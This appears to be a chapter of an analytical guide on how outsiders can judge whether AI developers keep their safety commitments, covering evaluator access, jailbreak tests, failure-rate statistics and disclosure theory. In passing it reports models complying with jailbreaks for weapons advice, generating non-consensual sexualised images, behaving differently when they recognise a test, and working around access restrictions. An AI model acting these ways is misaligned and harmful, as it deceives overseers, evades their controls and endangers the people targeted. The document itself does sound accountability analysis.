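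An outsider may conclude that Apollo had access to two checkpoints before release, that it did not think it had time to reach a formal assessment, and that Anthropic released the model without one. Anthropic disclosed this in its own card, which counts slightly in its favour. A reader who saw only Apollo's name in a list of testers could easily have assumed that Apollo was satisfied.

Outsiders cannot tell from this episode whether Apollo found the model dangerous or safe. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for the test than the ten days between the second checkpoint and the release. The episode doesn't prove that Anthropic rushed Apollo on purpose, since the experiments might have taken months on any schedule, or Apollo might have had too few people free to do them.

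Whether Anthropic broke its framework depends on whether the version in force on 5 February required an assessment from Apollo or a substitute. The UK institute had also tested the model for three working days, and CAISI had tested it within a one-week window, so the model had some outside testing despite Apollo's decision. On 12 March, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, after Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy. The public could learn from the review how well Anthropic had argued its case, but the model had already been on sale for five weeks.

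### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), gave a best guess that the risk was low.

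METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and after reading them METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

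Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but misleading. Agreement based on a model's limited capabilities stops applying as models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. An outsider should therefore record an evaluator's view of a conclusion separately from its view of the argument for it. METR's review modestly supports Anthropic's conclusion, but it is also evidence against relying on the company's methods.

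Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If Anthropic had recorded an event wrongly there, METR would have had little chance of noticing, so the review does not independently confirm the facts. It is stronger evidence about the withheld examples, which METR had read and the public had not.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments before publication and changed none of its conclusions. A right of approval does the least damage when the developer allows serious criticism to be published, as Anthropic did here.

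### The terms for METR's staff inside Anthropic

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that material and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead.

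The team has six members, who have use of Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. None of these arrangements applied to the October review, which METR had agreed to under the older terms. An outsider has to check which terms applied to each report, just as they have to check which version of a framework applied.

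METR soon had to use its right to disclose redactions. From August to October 2026, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

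Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of forecasts among the items withheld. Some of the uncertainty is still visible, since METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Readers cannot check how METR combined that estimate with the evidence it considered more important.

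The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

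Even so, an evaluator with this much access can find things outsiders can't see. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR found in the private version of the report that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. One leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these details, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to 2.

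The difference matters for adherence because a developer's duties under its framework can depend on whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider should not treat this as a finding that they had, but it is a good reason to ask Anthropic what it would have been required to do in that case and whether it did so.

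### Who pays, who chooses and who can refuse

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and used most of them to analyse data. METR has other funding, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. An evaluator with that much funding does not need any one developer's fees, but it can't buy access to a developer's internal systems.

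The developer also chooses the evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team would have difficulty meeting a strict reading of the last condition, since it works with Anthropic's equipment and needs Anthropic's permission to continue. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

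Anthropic has already limited the scope of METR's work. Midway through the study, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, and outsiders can't infer what the check would have found. They know it was dropped because METR was free to report what it had been unable to do.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and social ties like METR's to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. According to a later disclosure, one member of the team studying Anthropic had discussed a job there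 and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The criticism applies most strongly to the role Anthropic has proposed for evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments." He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. METR's two November publications also dealt mainly with the speed of research and the level of risk, so an outsider cannot treat them as a general audit of whether Anthropic follows its framework.

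Gyges's argument is a weaker reason to ignore METR's findings. Social ties and dependence on access would tend to make METR too lenient, yet it has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, suggested that the company may have crossed a threshold and told the public how much Anthropic redacted. Criticism that goes against an evaluator's interests deserves more weight than its agreement. When METR agrees with Anthropic about evidence nobody else may see, an outsider should report that as METR's judgement and look for another way to test it.

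## Testing the released model independently

Once a model is public, outsiders can test it without the developer's help. Anyone can question it through a chatbot, and researchers can pay to send it thousands of prompts automatically. If the developer has released the model's weights, outsiders can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't change it halfway through a test. Outsiders can use these tests to check some of what the developer said about the model, but not to learn which tests the developer ran before release.

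Outsiders can contradict a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability by demonstrating that ability once. A claim about how often a safeguard fails is harder to contradict. In April 2026, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) simulated planning a mass shooting in a conversation of about 20 minutes with ChatGPT, which resisted at first, then gave extensive advice, and eventually stopped cooperating. The conversation proves that the safeguard can fail, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. An outsider has to count failures over many prompts to contradict a published rate, and also has to match the original test conditions to contradict a benchmark score.

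### An ability the developer did not report

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 without publishing any results for hacking tests. The US testing centre CAISI ran the model on 285 hacking challenges and on ExploitBench, using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model solved 39% of the challenges and earned 21% of the available marks on ExploitBench. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

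These results supplied information missing from Z.ai's account but did not contradict it, because Z.ai had not denied that GLM-5.2 could hack. If it had written that the model had no significant hacking ability, the same scores would have refuted that claim.

### Safeguards that failed

In October 2025, NBC News published tests of OpenAI's models in *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*. The reporters used a single jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, and asked for help with things such as biological and chemical weapons.

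| Model | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download | 243 of 250 attempts (97%) |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 attempts |

The result for GPT-5-mini mattered because ChatGPT switched free users to it after ten messages in five hours. NBC News gave no sample sizes for that model or o4-mini, so readers can't tell how precise those two percentages are. Biotechnology researcher Stef Batalis reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often looked correct, but Batalis thought the instructions were unlikely to work as a whole. OpenAI replied that such requests violate its usage policies, that it might ban users who repeatedly make them, and that it constantly refines its models.

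Reuters ran a similar test on xAI's Grok in January 2026. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that on 14 January X, which has the same owner as xAI, announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images. Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 on 27–28 January, according to the Reuters story carried by the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In many cases the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

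Grok's compliance fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but with so few requests the drop could easily be chance. X had promised in its announcement to block sexualised images in Grok's public posts, and Reuters found that the public account produced fewer of them than before. But the reporters' results contradict X's broader claim that the restrictions would stop Grok from undressing real people.

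### Benchmark scores that came out lower

Candid.Technology reported that in December 2024 OpenAI's Mark Chen said its model o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in "aggressive test-time compute settings". The next-best model had solved 2%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, published a score of about 10% for it.

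Chance can't explain a gap that large on tests of 180 and 290 problems. Epoch suggested that the gap might come from OpenAI using better tools or more computing power, or from differences between the two sets of problems. A news report carried by BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's own December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI explained that the version it released was "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The original claim may therefore have been true of a model and a computing budget that customers never got.

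CAISI found a different kind of gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April 2026. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old, on nine benchmarks that CAISI (2026) had committed to in advance.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. It did not find that DeepSeek had misreported a score. But on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built itself, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The two models had seemed equal because of the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, so someone who only reproduced the published scores would not have noticed a problem.

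### How many failures contradict a claimed rate

Developers often publish very low failure rates for their safeguards. In its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI reported a violation rate of 0.00 on several thousand harmful requests. Because xAI rounded to two decimal places, the actual rate could be anything below 0.5%.

Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with 0.5% of harmful requests, and an outsider sends 200 comparable prompts. The outsider should expect one harmful answer. If the claim is true and the prompts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* harmful answers is:

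- P(*k*) = C(200, *k*) × 0.005^*k* × 0.995^(200 − *k*)

Here C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 200. The chances for six or more harmful answers add up to about 0.06%, so an outsider who finds six has strong evidence that the claimed rate is too low for those prompts. The outsider's estimate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 6.4%. Two harmful answers would be weak evidence, since a model with a true rate of 0.5% would give at least two in about 26% of such tests.

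If the outsider finds no harmful answers, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 200 prompts. After *n* prompts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.5%, the outsider would need about 600 prompts with no failures. The approximation is less accurate for small samples. For NBC News's 20 attempts on GPT-5, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 14%.

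The calculation also assumes that the outsider reports every test. Someone who checks 20 true claims and treats any result with less than a 5% chance of occurring as a contradiction should expect about one false alarm.

### How the choice of prompts undoes the comparison

This example depends on the outsider's prompts being comparable to the developer's, including in how hard they are to recognise as harmful. The model might comply with 0.1% of prompts that are easy to recognise and 4.1% of harder ones. If 90% of the developer's prompts are the easy kind, the overall rate is 0.5%, as the developer claimed. An outsider who sends 200 prompts of the harder kind should then expect about eight harmful answers, so finding six would not contradict the claim.

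The Grok 4.20 card shows how much the choice of test requests can matter. xAI measured the same model on several sets of harmful requests and got very different results.

| Test of Grok 4.20, single agent | Rate of harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| xAI's own set of single requests | 0% |
| Automated audit, in conversation | 14% |
| Automated audit, carrying out tasks | 18% |
| AgentHarm, a public set of malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime | 30% |

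An outsider who ran AgentHarm and got 30% would have reproduced one of xAI's results, even though the figure appears to contradict another. The same caution applies to *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an academic safety test on which Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 out of 1 for 670 English prompts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00. This is useful evidence that Grok 4.3 was less safe than the other two models on those prompts, but it does not contradict the 0% for Grok 4.20, which came from a different model version, set of prompts and grader.

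Outsiders usually can't test a model with the developer's prompts because companies typically withhold them, along with the instructions to graders. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that reproducing a published refusal rate requires the prompts, the grading rules and the exact version of the model. It proposes that qualified reviewers should see dangerous material in confidence, and that researchers who can't allow even this should make weaker claims.

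The measured failure rate also depends on the number of attempts at each prompt. If every prompt had a 0.5% chance of producing a harmful answer, an outsider who sent each prompt 50 times and counted any harmful answer as a failure would report a rate of about 22%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons between methods that were given different numbers of attempts. In one, researchers gave their own method 392 attempts at each request and a rival method one. The rate over many attempts may be the right one for judging the risk from a determined attacker, but an outsider can't compare it with a developer's rate for single attempts.

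Some supposedly harmful prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another team had written to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, that answering two others clearly would not, and that the remaining seven were borderline.

Graders make mistakes too, whether they are people or other AI models. The expected result is:

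- measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and a grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless ones. The measured rate would be about 3%, or six in 200, the same result that seemed to refute the developer's claim. An outsider who finds six failures should therefore have people with relevant knowledge read all six. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful is even riskier. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's open models, this method overstated the rate of harmful answers by two to three times in one kind of test and by six to sixteen times in another.

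### Why two honest tests disagree

Even with identical prompts and a perfect grader, an outsider and a developer may get different results because they tested different models. OpenAI released a different version of o3 than the one that got the highest score. xAI gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20 but reported most of its own results for the final version, so a disagreement between the testers' results and xAI's would not have shown that either was wrong.

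Elicitation, meaning how testers prompt and equip a model, can change its score. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also says it tends to report lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, probably because of differences in instructions, tools and computing budgets. A developer that has spent months learning how to get the best from its model will often get higher scores than an outsider who has had the model for a week.

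A safeguard may also exist only in the finished product. In its Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported separate results for the model and for the filter that screens users' messages. An outsider who tested the model without the filter would measure a higher rate of harmful answers than users of the product would see. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that tests through the companies' services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

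A company can also change its safeguards between two tests without announcing it. *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a forum post, describes tests on 10 and 11 July 2025, just after Grok 4's release. By 15 July, the tester noticed that xAI had added simple filters for certain queries, though these did not stop the failures the post describes. Someone who first tried the blocked queries on 15 July might have concluded that the tester had made up the earlier results. Reuters asked X and xAI whether they had changed anything between its two rounds of tests, but got no answer.

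Outsiders can rule out some of these explanations by recording the date, the exact version, the settings and how they accessed the model, and by repeating the test later. They can also start, as CAISI did, by reproducing a score the developer has published. If they can't reproduce it, their own set-up may be at fault.

### When a failed test shows a breach

A test that contradicts a developer's claim shows that the claim was wrong or overstated. To show that the developer breached its framework, an outsider also needs a commitment in the framework that covers what was tested. For example, six harmful answers in 200 are about 335 times as likely if the true rate of harmful answers is 3% as if it is 0.5%, but they are not evidence of a breach unless the framework includes a commitment about that rate.

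In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots. In 18 scenarios, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks such as school shootings and synagogue bombings (Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). Meta AI assisted in 97% of its responses, according to ASIS International. Meta's framework at the time did not cover shootings or bombings, so no rate of assistance could have breached it. The 10% score for o3 did not breach a safety commitment either, because OpenAI had made none about mathematics problems.

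To show a breach, outside tests must also concern a commitment that was in force at the time. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had released the model without a system card, though an adviser said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities. There was therefore no published refusal rate for the July tests to contradict. The tests were good evidence that Grok 4's safeguards were weak, but they could not show a breach of xAI's 1-in-20 limit on restricted queries, which xAI set in a framework published six weeks later, on 20 August.

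Even while that limit applied, an outsider would have struggled to prove a breach, because xAI tied the limit to an internal set of queries that outsiders do not have. It did so again when it kept the limit in its December 2025 framework. If a researcher had written 200 similar queries and Grok had answered 40 of them, the rate would have been 20%, four times the limit. xAI could have replied that its queries were different, or that some of the researcher's queries asked for information anyone could find online, which the framework allowed in some cases. The researcher could fairly have said that the result made a breach likely and asked xAI to publish its own figure.

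In NBC News's tests, the jailbreak worked on o4-mini 93% of the time. OpenAI's earlier statement that the model had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release could still be true, because the programme may not have included that jailbreak. An outsider alleging a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* would have to show that OpenAI had rated the model High and that the model's safeguards as a whole were insufficient. OpenAI could point to protections that the reporters did not test, such as alerting staff or the police to dangerous users. This defence is weaker for gpt-oss, because OpenAI can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers.

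A failure to reproduce a company's results may not breach its framework either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic half marks for replication because the company promised to publish material about its tests but did not require anyone else to repeat them.

### When a passed test reassures too much

Outside tests can also make a model look safer than it is. NBC News tried its jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and none of them gave help with weapons. Three months earlier, the forum tester had found ways past Grok 4's safeguards. xAI may have improved the safeguards in the meantime, but NBC News's result does not show this, because a model that blocks one jailbreak can still fail against another.

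CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how a narrow test could mislead. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that its hacking safeguards worked. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step without an openly malicious purpose. Similarly, no publicly available attack hijacked the model while it worked through emails and documents, but when CAISI developed attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for less time than the American models CAISI tested.

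Prompt-only tests of a model with downloadable weights give only a lower limit on its danger, because anyone running the model can remove its refusals. Tests of ability can also underestimate a model if it refuses tasks it could do. CAISI switched off some safeguards when it measured the American models' hacking skills, but ordinary outsiders have to test the public versions.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI cautioned that the model could also have noticed without saying so. Outsiders can make their prompts look like ordinary use, but they can't confirm that the model mistook the test for real use.

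Reproducing a benchmark score may also be falsely reassuring. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions, owned them, and could see all but 50 along with their solutions. The disclosure isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on them. But if it had, an outsider who ran the same questions would have got the same inflated score. Only a separate result for the 50 hidden questions could have revealed the inflation.

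## Interpreting missing disclosures

A developer that promised to publish something by a certain date and didn't has broken that promise, whatever the reason. If it made no such promise, its silence is at most evidence of some other failure, such as skipping a test or hiding a bad result.

To show that a developer broke a promise to publish test results, an outsider needs the text of the promise and a thorough search for the missing document. This does not show that the developer skipped the tests, because it may have run every test without publishing the results. To treat the missing document as evidence of skipped tests or another failure, the outsider also has to estimate how often a developer that did everything else right would have published nothing.

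### The argument that silence is damning

Two economists gave reasons for assuming the worst of a company that doesn't disclose information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it to buyers.

Suppose the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm either proves its quality or stays silent. Buyers first assume that silent firms are average, at 50. Every firm above 50 then gains by disclosing, which leaves only firms below 50 silent. Buyers who notice this lower their estimate of silent firms to 25, so firms between 25 and 50 disclose too, and the average quality of silent firms falls to 12.5. Once the original estimate of 50 has halved six times, it is below 1. In the end, all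 but the very worst firms disclose, and buyers are right to assume the worst of any that don't. Economists call this unravelling.

People make the same argument informally when they say an AI developer would have published its safety tests if the results had been good. The argument depends on several conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

Full unravelling requires that disclosure have almost no drawbacks for the firm. If disclosing sets a firm back by the equivalent of 10 points of quality, unravelling stops at 20. A firm at 20 that disclosed would get credit for 20 and lose 10, leaving it with 10, the average quality of the silent firms below it. For AI developers, the drawbacks include helping attackers, informing competitors and giving regulators or litigants material to use.

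Buyers also have to be sure that the firm has the information. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that unravelling stops early if some firms lack the information and cannot prove that they lack it. If half the firms in the example don't know their own quality, those that do will disclose it only if it is above about 41. About 71% of the silent firms will then be firms that don't know their quality.

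An AI developer that promised to test its model has less of an excuse for not knowing whether the model is dangerous. If it published no results because it ran no tests, its silence may not mean that it is hiding a danger, but it still broke its promise to test. Outsiders therefore need to decide whether they are using the missing results to judge the model's danger or the developer's compliance.

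Finally, buyers have to be sceptical enough. If they judged every silent firm to be a 35, all firms below 35 would stay silent, and their true average would be 17.5. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in a laboratory whether people are as sceptical as the theory assumes. Participants played 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round, one player received a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to the other player or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more the closer they came, while the players with the secret earned more the higher the guess.

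According to the theory, every player with a 2 or higher should show it, and guessers should assume that a silent player has a 1. In the experiment, players showed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and without repeated feedback many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence. The players who withheld numbers had predicted fairly accurately how guessers would respond. For example, if a guesser guesses 2.5 when a player is silent, a player with a 2 does better by hiding it.

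Readers of system cards also rarely learn what a company left out, so they get little practice at judging omissions. The experiment is only a rough guide to AI, though. Its guessers knew that the other player had a number, while readers of a system card may not know whether the company has a result to report. And watchdogs, whose job is to look for misconduct, may well be too suspicious.

### How much a silence should change the verdict

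Outsiders can use the likelihood ratio to treat silence as evidence without treating it as proof. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer skipped a promised test, and that 90% of developers that skip one say nothing about it. How much the developer's silence should change the 20% estimate then depends on how often developers that ran the test also say nothing.

| Developers that ran the test but say nothing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the developer skipped it |
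|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | About 27% |
| 5% | 18 | About 82% |

A missing disclosure is strong evidence that a developer broke its framework if developers that follow theirs usually publish that information, and almost no evidence if they usually don't. Outsiders should therefore spend more time finding out what compliant developers usually publish than imagining what a noncompliant one would hide.

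A developer's earlier system cards are the natural place to look, but there are rarely enough of them to justify a figure as low as 5%. One cautious estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary omission and one imaginary inclusion to the record:

- estimated chance of omission = (omissions + 1) ÷ (cards + 2)

If a developer ran the test for six earlier models and reported it every time, the estimated chance that it would leave out a test it had run is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. The likelihood ratio is then 7.2, and the chance that the developer skipped the test this time is about 64%. The outsider would need 18 earlier cards without an omission to lower the 12.5% estimate to 5%.

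### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the complaint concerned the system cards for GPT-5.6, including its June preview, and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released these models after publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. The cards gave none of the framework's risk tiers and, the Midas Project argued, did not assess loss of control, the danger that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

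Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules under the law but have to follow them. The accusation therefore depends on what OpenAI promised to do with its tiers.

OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and says it reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It does not explicitly promise to publish the tiers, only to publish "details of these assessments" in a system card or elsewhere when it launches a model. It also does not promise to send the tiers to officials. However, it records the results of its assessments in a model report, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give officials such reports in full, so European officials may have seen tiers that the public has not.

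Readers can work out some of the missing tier numbers, so their absence is less serious than it first appears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra ratings under the *Preparedness Framework* that closely match two of the tiers.

| Risk | Tiers in the governance framework | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | A rating of Critical, defined in almost the same words as Tier 3 |
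| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | A rating of High for biology and chemistry, which corresponds to Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet, because OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | No tier exists to report |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Tests of alignment, monitoring and self-improvement, but no tier |

The cyberattack row also shows why missing tiers are poor evidence of missing assessments. OpenAI clearly assessed Astra's hacking ability in detail, since it rated the model Critical and described the tests, but it published no tier for that risk either. It appears to have decided to report in the older framework's terms. That decision would explain the missing tiers in all the cards, so an outsider should not count each one as separate evidence of a breach.

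Loss of control is harder to explain this way, because the *Preparedness Framework* has no category for it. The Midas Project made this point, which is the strongest part of the accusation. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, without the qualification it attaches to the tiers. The report SB 53 requires by release day must cover a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk, in the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but not manipulation as such. If OpenAI estimated the risk of losing control of Astra, it therefore had to publish a summary by release day, and if it made no estimate, it did not follow the practice described in its governance framework.

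OpenAI could answer that it did publish a summary, in the card's long section on alignment. In one test, Astra worked around warnings and access restrictions in 19% of trials at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated Astra doing more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These results bear directly on loss of control, so OpenAI did publish some evidence about the danger.

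But readers still have to draw the conclusion themselves. For loss of control, Tier 2 describes a model that matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. In the card, OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. An outsider can't tell from this whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached Tier 2, or how likely and severe it thought the harm might be. A court would have to decide whether test results without such a conclusion count as a summary of an assessment.

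OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and said the governance framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations. This accounts for the format of the cards but does not show whether OpenAI assessed loss of control. OpenAI could have settled that question by stating when it made the assessment and where it published the summary.

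OpenAI still left out the tiers after the accusation. On 22 September, eight days after Fortune's article, it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card and again rated them under the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI had thought the omission was an oversight, it would probably have added the tiers then, so the omission looks deliberate. But it fits OpenAI's belief that it doesn't owe the public the tiers just as well as it fits a wish to hide them.

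California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, mainly over issues other than the missing tiers. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in the state's investigation of incidents involving OpenAI, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and said the state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with Californian law. The lawsuit, filed on 15 November, accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The lawsuit makes control over OpenAI's models a more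 urgent question, but an outsider should not treat it as confirmation that the missing tiers broke SB 53.

### Grok 4 and GPT-4.1

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report. Nolan asked the company whether a system card existed or would appear, and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

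How much outsiders could infer from xAI's silence about Grok 4's safety tests depends on whether they compare it with other companies or with xAI's own past practice. Most leading companies published some safety information about their most powerful models, even if late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so xAI's silence was unusual. But xAI had also published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok, so it would probably have published none for Grok 4 whatever the results. Outsiders could therefore infer little about Grok 4 itself, though xAI's habit of not publishing was a fair reason to trust the company less.

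It is also hard to show that xAI's silence broke a promise. xAI had not joined the 2023 White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments it had signed call for public reporting but set no deadline for a report on each model. In July 2025 its own framework was still a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. SB 53 was not yet in force. An outsider could fairly say that xAI had fallen short of the transparency it endorsed in Seoul, but would have struggled to show that it had missed a deadline.

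xAI published a card for Grok 4 that August, with test results. Anyone who had concluded in July that xAI had no results to publish would have had to reconsider. But a card published after release can include tests that the developer ran after release, so the results do not by themselves confirm what Hendrycks said about July.

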